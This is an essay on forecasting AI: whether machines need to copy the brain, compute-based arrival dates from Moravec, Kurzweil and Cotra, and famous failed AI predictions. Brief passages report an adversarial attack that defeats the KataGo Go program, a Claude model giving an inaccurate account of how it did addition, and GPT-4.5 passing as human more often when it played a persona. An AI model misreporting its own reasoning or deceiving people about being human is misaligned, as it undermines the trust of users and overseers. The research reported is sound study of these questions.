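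Artificial neural networks copy only some features of the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a simple mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used the idea to build a machine that learned. The networks that first did well at recognizing images owe their layered design partly to studies of the visual system of cats. But engineers train them by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains do this, at least in the same form. A forecaster who used the flight analogy in 1995 to dismiss brain-inspired designs would have been badly wrong.

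### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and reward, gave the best-known recent version of the case against imitation in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that seventy years of AI research had shown that general methods which can use ever more computation work best in the end. In his account, researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually other researchers get much further by using search or learning on a larger scale. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. Computing power is more or less fixed during a single project, so adding knowledge by hand looks like the best way to improve a program, but far more computing power becomes available over a longer period.

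In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton objected to building people's ideas of how their own minds work into AI systems. The essay is sometimes misread as an argument against copying the brain. A neural network very roughly copies some of the brain's physical structure but learns its contents, so it belongs with the methods that succeeded in his examples.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that the winners also depended on human ingenuity. Designers of image-recognition networks, for instance, had built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's list also has a selection effect, because he chose the four fields in 2019, knowing how each had turned out, and could not have included a field in which large-scale learning had not yet won. Since then, the lesson has done well as a forecast about language, where much of the improvement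 came from larger networks trained on more text, but it includes no estimate of how much computation any particular capability will need.

Daniel Kokotajlo applied the flight analogy to AI forecasts in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He disputed the common argument that machines to match the brain must be far away because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient, pointing out that birds were all three when the Wrights flew. He suggested that some key resource may matter more than understanding, because engineers can find a workable design by experiment once the resource is plentiful. For flight the resource was engine power per pound, and for AI it may be network size and the amount of training.

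The history of flight supports his criticism more than his suggestion. Complexity and mystery turned out to be bad reasons to expect a long wait. But Langley failed with a far more powerful engine than the Wrights had. Readily available engine power made success more likely, but it didn't determine who would succeed or when.

### Searle: a simulated storm leaves nobody wet

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects the first premise when the capability is understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing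 that he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

Searle had tried the Chinese room example on AI researchers. Some replied that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, and would still know no Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and legs. He replied that some of the symbols would then come from the camera without his knowing it. A third group proposed simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man could do this with a large set of water pipes, turning a valve for each connection between cells, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. In Searle's view, simulating understanding does not produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He argued that a machine with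 a mind would need causal powers equal to those of a brain.

Some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives the actual sum, and a simulated chess player's checkmate ends the game. When the result is information, the output is all a user needs. Searle accepts much of this. He says his adding machine can calculate without understanding, and that a system could have human capacities "in some realm" without any mental states. He also allows that a different chemistry might produce a mind. So even if his argument is sound, nothing follows from it about what machines will be able to do. The researcher surveys define high-level machine intelligence by the tasks machines can accomplish, so someone who agrees with Searle could still expect it as early as next year.

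Several mechanisms may be able to do the same job, but that doesn't mean every mechanism can. Searle notes in a later lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that engineers can make carburettors of brass or steel, but nobody claims they can make them out of pigeons. A carburettor has to produce a physical effect, and most materials can't produce it. Writers on computation had claimed that pigeons trained to peck in the right order could carry out a computation. This is true in principle, but a pigeon computer would be too slow to use.

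### The Churchlands: some mechanisms are too slow

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, thought that the Chinese room proved nothing. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they imagine a man waving a magnet in a dark room soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet makes such waves, but the room stays dark because the man is waving it too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A critic wrongly concludes from the darkness that Maxwell was mistaken. The Churchlands agree that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they deny that it shows what symbols could do in a different arrangement or at a different speed. They also ask which of the brain's causal powers a machine would need, and they compare demanding all of them to requiring an artificial flying device to lay eggs.

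Their own objection to the AI of the time was about performance. Turing had proved that a simple symbol-handling machine can compute anything that can be worked out by step-by-step rules, given the right program and enough memory and time. Many researchers concluded that how the brain works did not matter. Yet by the late 1970s these researchers' programs were taking far longer than an eye and brain to recognize objects, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a nerve.

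Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had explained part of the difficulty in 1982. A nerve cell needs a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognize a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row and must do an enormous number of things at each one. In the layered networks the Churchlands describe, all the units in a layer add up their inputs at the same time, so a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. The Churchlands expected machines with this kind of structure to achieve a lot, and doubted that the older programs would.

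Churchland and Churchland's forecast has turned out well on capability, since neural networks took over image recognition after 2012 and later translation and Go. Their subtitle was about conscious machines, and nobody can settle whether that part was right. The success of neural networks weakens the flight argument only if the argument is taken to mean that mechanism is irrelevant. Mechanism affects speed and cost, and therefore when a capability arrives. But the useful features of the brain were general ones, parallel operation and learning, rather than its chemistry. The Churchlands themselves cite a silicon retina, built by Carver Mead at Caltech, that gave much the same output as a cat's.

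### Dreyfus: skill needs a body and a situation

Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. A hungry person in a restaurant knows at once to look at the menu and ignore the color of the ceiling. A program that tried to work this out from stored facts would need rules for deciding which facts are relevant, then rules for when to apply those rules, without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already familiar with the situation. According to Churchland and Churchland, most AI researchers dismissed him as short-sighted. They later ran into the problem he had described, as programs given more knowledge took longer to find the relevant part. Dreyfus did not deny that some artificial system might think.

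Language models have confirmed one half of his view and weakened the other. They learned their background knowledge from text, not from rules that people wrote down, as a critic of rules might have hoped. But they can discuss what to do in a restaurant well without having bodies.

A defender of Dreyfus can say that language models borrow from millions of writers who had bodies, and that this won't be enough for everything. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, comparing how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models came close to people on features such as pleasantness, did worse on sensory features, and did worst on features involving movement. Models that had also learned from images rated visual features more like people did. The result suggests that experience of the world adds something that text leaves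 out, but it doesn't show that the experience has to come through a living body.

### Chess, Go and conversation

Chess is the clearest case for the argument. In 1950 Claude Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play it. The computer could examine every line of play to a fixed depth, or only the promising ones, as strong players do. Shannon preferred the second. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent many years on a program that was meant to plan as a master does, but it never became a strong player. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster examines a few. Its builders had also given it a great deal of chess knowledge, so it did not win by search alone, but no person plays chess by searching on that scale. Its win came 47 years after Shannon described the basic method.

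The same approach failed at Go, partly because Go has many more legal moves per turn. If a player has *b* legal moves on each turn, there are *b*ᵈ ways for the next *d* turns to go. A program can skip the lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best cuts the number to about 2*b*^(*d*/2). Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions in three minutes. That is enough to look 13 turns ahead in chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves, but only eight or nine in Go, where it has about 250. Worse, nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead in the middle of a game of Go, whereas counting the pieces gives a rough idea in chess.

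DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, solved both problems with neural networks that learned to judge positions and suggest moves. Its AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from the rules alone and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A professional who played five games a day for fifty years would play only about 91,000, so although the network was loosely brain-like, it learned very differently from a human player.

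Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and they need far more text than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion word pieces, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with five-minute conversations. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a certain kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. Hayes and Ford had suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, which now looks too pessimistic for short chats. They had also warned that the test would reward "an artificial con artist", and GPT-4.5's higher score when playing a character supports that warning.

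### Equal scores and different mistakes

A machine can match people on average and still go wrong in different places. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a way to measure this in 2020. Suppose that two observers label the same pictures and are right with frequencies *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

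*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the pictures. If the share actually observed is *a*, the consistency of their errors is

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree in this sense on 82% of pictures by chance. If half of each observer's mistakes are on pictures the other also gets wrong, *a* is 90% and κ is 0.44. Geirhos and his colleagues found that people made mistakes on much the same pictures as one another, and so did networks, but κ between people and networks was only a little above zero. A follow-up in 2021 found that networks with much more training data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

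In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect until too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against an opponent running KataGo. In 2024 Wang, Gleave and several colleagues tested three ways of repairing the fault, and newly trained attackers defeated all three. A forecast that machines would play better than any person against normal opponents was right, but it would have been wrong to predict that they would have no weakness a good amateur could exploit.

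In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested language models on puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. When the researchers presented the grids as text, the best models solved about as many puzzles as people did. But when asked to state the rule, the models gave one that relied on an accidental feature of the examples more often than people did. When the grids were images, the models got far fewer answers right but often still stated the correct rule. A benchmark score can therefore overstate a capability in one format and understate it in another.

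Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum, another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When the model was asked how it did this, its reply described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. That explanation was wrong, so a model's own account is weak evidence about its mechanism.

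Comparisons of AI models with the brain have found more similarity than the flight analogy might suggest. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn descriptions of photographs into lists of numbers. They could use these numbers to predict activity in the higher visual areas of people looking at the photographs, although nobody had designed the model to resemble those areas. The similarity may come from the task, much as aeronautical engineers could recognize a gull's wing as an airfoil once they understood airfoils.

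But the similarity has limits. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas grew early on, along with their grammar, then levelled off while other abilities kept improving. In vision, Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre (2025) found that more accurate networks used to be better models of the brain, but that the trend reversed as networks approached human accuracy. The method is also in dispute. Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2025) showed that simple facts, such as a word's position in the text, can predict some of the same brain recordings about as well as a language model does. These studies don't refute the argument, which is that machines may work differently from brains, not that they must.

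### Which forecasts the argument bears on

If machines need not copy biological mechanisms, the lack of a biological part does not by itself show that a machine lacks an ability. For example, a machine without neurons might still prove theorems. It also doesn't follow that scientists must understand the brain before anyone can build a thinking machine. The Wrights flew years before anyone had a good mathematical theory of a wing, and engineers built conversational programs without a theory of conversation.

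The argument does not count against a forecast based on measured failures. Churchland and Churchland doubted the older vision programs because they were slow, and the fact that aeroplanes fly without feathers does not address that problem. Similarly, if someone expects a current method to stall because its errors on some kind of task have stopped falling, a reply should address those errors. The argument also does not show that a machine with human-level scores will be as reliable as a person on unfamiliar cases, or that it understands anything in Searle's sense.

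The argument also gives no basis for predicting when such a machine will be built. Henson was right in 1843 that a fixed-wing machine could carry passengers, but he was about seventy years too early.

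## Arrival dates calculated from the brain's computing power

Engineers who don't copy the brain's mechanism might still borrow a number from it. Since the 1970s several forecasters have estimated how much computation a brain performs, projected the price of computing, and read off the year when that much becomes affordable. If a machine needs *R* operations per second, buyers can afford *A* today, and the affordable amount doubles every *D* years, the wait is

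*D* × log₂(*R*/*A*) years,

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. This gives a date for the hardware. To get a date for machine intelligence, the forecaster must also assume that people will know how to use the hardware by the time they can afford it.

### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked on computer vision with machines that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), which he found hopelessly slow. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching with that of computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of his machines. Colleagues found this very pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. But Moravec (1978), in *Today's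 Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he started again from the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose job scientists understood and robot vision programs could imitate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the later version of the calculation:

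1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

The third step is the weakest. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. The 1998 paper gives figures of 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹². Moravec scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be larger, but with the paper's figures this makes the answer 100 times higher.

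Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

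Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Readers who checked *Mind Children* disagreed. In the book, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 home machines to do the same by 2030. He put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. By 1998 his estimate of the computing power required had risen tenfold, but the price of computing was falling faster, so the date for the $1,000 machine hardly changed. Moravec chose that price because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when there were already plenty of real ones. He expected machines to match people at everything within another half-century, or by about 2048.

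### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023.

Kurzweil bet Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He allowed extra years after the hardware would be ready for developing the software, which he expected to come largely from scanning the brain and working out how its regions operate. His forecast therefore relied on the brain for some of the mechanism as well as for the amount of computing power. The language models that now do well in short Turing tests were not developed that way.

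### Cotra's training costs

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a machine must first learn. He knew this, and suggested in 1998 that factories might train robot programs on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own processors. He did not include the computing power needed for training when he calculated his date.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made training the center of the calculation. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she estimated the cost of training one model that would have this effect if people used copies of it everywhere. The main version of her estimate multiplies three quantities:

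training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

In Yudkowsky's rounded version of her figures, a brain-sized network needs 10¹⁶ operations per second to run and 10¹³ examples to train. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If the network can learn only from seeing how a day's work turned out, each example lasts about 10⁵ seconds and training takes 10³⁴ operations. With year-long examples, it takes about 3 × 10³⁶. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

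Cotra also considered other biological quantities, or "anchors". One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Another was the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. She weighted the anchors and combined them with projections of chip prices, spending, and improvements in algorithms. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100.

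Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her forecast moved earlier because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought that training on short examples might achieve more than she had assumed, and found recent progress surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the huge investments required were reasons for a later date.

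### How far an error moves the date

If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, affordable computation must double about ten more times to make up the difference. That makes the arrival date ten years later if computation doubles every year, and twenty years later if it doubles every two years. The table also includes two faster growth rates, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year, which come up again below.

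| Requirement wrong by a factor of | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 40 years | 20 years | 11 years | 6 years |

This is why the method appeals to people who admit knowing little about the brain. They can misjudge its computing power by a factor of a thousand and still get the decade nearly right. But an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10²³ to 10³⁵, takes 22 years to close if computation grows 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that machines lack something other than computing power.

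### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the prospect of human-level AI since the 1990s, thinks the brain's computing power is irrelevant to forecasting when such AI will arrive. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because machines and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently.

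He argues that the date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a builder with that knowledge needs. Forecasters can graph only the first, and the third keeps falling as knowledge grows. Researchers also look for methods that need less computation, so he expected the first human-level AI to come from a method that Cotra's parameters did not describe.

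Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report's estimate is closer to a bound than a prediction of which method will work. It estimates when one expensive method becomes affordable, and anyone who finds a cheaper one will succeed sooner. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and no better measure existed. AI performance does improve steadily with more computation.

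In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that computation deserves most of a forecaster's attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Paul Christiano wrote that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost well over a thousandfold. He added that no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to modern strength, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

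Yudkowsky had also tested the report's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years. He thought it implied that someone using 2006 methods could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. Cotra replied that her definition gives a good team several years to develop a method for the task, and she thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation. Her answer is hard to check because nobody can now run that experiment.

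Evidence from before 2020 supports Yudkowsky, because a supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, ten times Moravec's later figure for the brain, and nobody knew how to make it think. Progress since then favors the replies. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but GPT models have improved well past that point, although today's systems also use training methods that GPT-3 lacked. A bound of Karnofsky's kind holds only if the expensive method of adding computation works, as it has so far.

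### The dates in October 2026

| Forecast | What was due | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | human equivalence | "perhaps by the next decade" | wrong (overestimate) |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 | right |
| Moravec, 1988 | human equivalence | 2028 | open |
| Moravec, 1998 | hardware to match a brain for $1,000 | before 2030 | speed about right, memory far short |
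| Moravec, 1998 | machines that match people at everything | about 2048 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 | 2023 | wrong (overestimate) |
| Kurzweil | a machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | median 2052 | open |
| Cotra, 2022 | transformative AI | median 2040 | open |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $6 million. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $999 graphics card, the RTX 5080, which does about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second and more than 10¹⁴ at the lower precision that AI programs often use. But Moravec also called for 100 million megabytes of memory, a byte for each connection in the brain, and the card has about 16,000 megabytes. The card came out two years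 after Kurzweil's date, and he required about 350 times its ordinary speed.

His forecast that nobody would spend millions on computers for AI was completely wrong. Cotra did much better on spending and on chip prices, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but she greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Her main source had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She doubted that progress on such a narrow test would carry over to transformative AI, so she assumed about 1.3-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI has since put the rate for leading models at about threefold a year. Measured in doublings, her adjustment explains roughly a third of the shortfall. The rest arose because the source's own rate was lower than Epoch's, and Alexander suggests this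 is because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast.

Overall, effective computation (available computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, where she had expected 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model had given a median of 2043. John Crox put the measured rates into it and got 2030. The change shows how much the date depends on the growth rate, but it doesn't show that the brain was the right basis for the forecast, because 2030 is itself an unresolved forecast. Marius Hobbhahn had already said that the original model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates. A range of values would have given more weight to early dates.

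The computing requirement can be compared only roughly with recent models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would have taken about 10²⁹ operations in 2020, which is the amount that a brain-sized network would need if it learned from one-second examples. Neither Grok 4 nor any model since has had an effect like that of the industrial revolution, so the one-second version of the estimate was probably too low. Alexander rejects it too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. METR, a group that tests AI models, has measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model in 2026, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. But Cotra's seconds refer to how long a network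 must wait for feedback on each example, not to the length of the tasks it can complete, so a system that learns from short examples may still manage long tasks.

Moravec's 1978 forecast and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were too early. Cotra's 2052 now looks too late to most people who follow the subject, and Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models based on computation fall in the 2030s, but Cotra's date can't be scored as too late until transformative AI arrives. The time remaining until the forecast date has also varied, although Yudkowsky suspected when he saw Cotra's median that the method always put the goal thirty years away. Moravec's date was about ten years away in 1978 and forty in 1988, and Cotra's second median was eighteen years away.

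Some forecasters still project computing power but no longer use the brain to estimate how much is needed. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over the work of programmers at a leading AI company, now bases that estimate on the time horizons METR has measured on coding tasks.

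## Well-known predictions about AI that failed, in both directions

Moravec and Cotra published their calculations, so anyone can see which input was wrong. Most famous predictions about AI came with much less support, perhaps a list of promising programs or an opinion about what playing chess requires. People also quote them as single sentences, without their original conditions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) advise judging an old prediction by what people knew at the time, because someone who knows the outcome finds it hard to believe it was ever in doubt.

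### The Dartmouth summer

In August 1955, four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described the goal as making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. It predicted that a well-chosen group working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

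The Dartmouth proposal predicted only a significant advance on at least one of its listed tasks, though later writers often describe it as a promise to build a thinking machine in two months. Armstrong and colleagues read it more closely but still call its predictions very wrong, because every task proved much harder than the proposers expected and remained unfinished in 2014. The proposal had not claimed that any of them would be finished. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial program running at the meeting was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and its creators had brought it with them. Most participants stayed for only part of the summer, so the group never worked together as planned. The forecast was probably too hopeful, but nobody can score it properly.

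A firmer claim in the same document has held up worse. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory. Seventy years later, nobody has written a program that can hold a sensible conversation on a machine with so little memory.

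Armstrong and colleagues think that a neutral reader in 1955 should still have trusted the proposers, who had built computers, written programs, and divided the problem into parts. Computers already did mathematical work that people regarded as highly skilled, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that understanding plain English would be much harder.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw, drew up the best-known list of AI forecasts. Simon read it out at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and the text appeared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted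 as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth prediction is often shortened. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quotes it as a forecast that most psychological theories would be either computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasons for his prediction. One program had learned to tell two letters of the alphabet apart, another played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. Others designed small electric motors or composed counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. He was extrapolating from how quickly the first ones had appeared.

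IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so the chess forecast took almost forty years to come true instead of ten. The theorem forecast took about as long. In October 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though people had posed the problem. Whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics count. By 1967 many psychologists described the mind as a processor of information, but most of their theories were not about programs.

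The early successes had been easier than they looked. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work on logic by using heuristics, rules of thumb for what to try first. Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. According to Dreyfus, the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and nobody had improved it since. In 1965 Dreyfus also checked a forecast whose date had already passed. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine was doing so by then.

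The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the list long before its deadline. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he advised anyone who wanted to be honored as a prophet in his own time to follow a Principle of Optimism, "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his opinion of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

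Simon never retracted his four predictions. In September 1998 Rapaport, a colleague writing about the Turing test, asked him for the source of the chess prediction. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again, for the same reasons. This is defensible for the chess forecast if timing is ignored, but anyone who had planned for it to come true by 1967 would have been three decades early.

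### Twenty years, a generation, and three to eight years

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He meant that this would be technically possible, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs. His claim is therefore close to full automation of labor, as the term is used in the researcher surveys. His date of 1985 was more than a century earlier than the one researchers gave in the 2023 survey.

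Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Programs in the mid-1990s could play chess well but could not reliably describe a photograph, so the prediction failed even on a loose reading of "substantially".

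A more extreme prediction under Minsky's name appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The reporter Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky later denied having said it. There is some reason to believe him, because in his 1967 book he expected the work to take a generation. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought fifteen years more likely, but no such machine existed by 1985 either.

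### Turing's fifty years

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. Armstrong and colleagues shorten this to a 30% pass rate by 2000, which omits the storage condition.

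The condition matters because Turing derived the date partly from it. He thought that the brain stored between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, mostly visual impressions, and that 10⁹ would be enough for conversation. He himself could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people would write

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

digits in fifty years, provided that they threw nothing away. The storage arrived on time, since 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes and many home computers had about that much memory in 2000. But nobody had written the program.

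In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges in London that it was human. This technically met Turing's criterion, but the program posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment with GPT-4.5 is much better evidence. Depending on which result counts, Turing's forecast was 14 to 25 years too early, a modest error for a forecast made fifty years ahead. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he thought a machine that could face any question at all was at least a hundred years away.

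### Dreyfus and the limits of chess programs

Dreyfus correctly expected little progress by Simon's deadline. Armstrong and colleagues find his 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient" on several matters, including how much difficulty computers would have with the ambiguity of ordinary language. He also suggested that a chess player who could ask a machine to count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines.

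Dreyfus put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. He thought these computers were near their limits, and that significant developments would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus argued that chess has too many possible lines of play for a program to examine them all, so it must evaluate positions partway through a line, for instance by checking whether a piece is in danger. But danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead, and whether a capture would expose a king, and some of these facts depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a program would either use crude definitions and play crudely, or seek an exact definition, keep reasoning in a circle, and never make a move. People avoid this, in his view, by making "danger" only as precise as the position requires.

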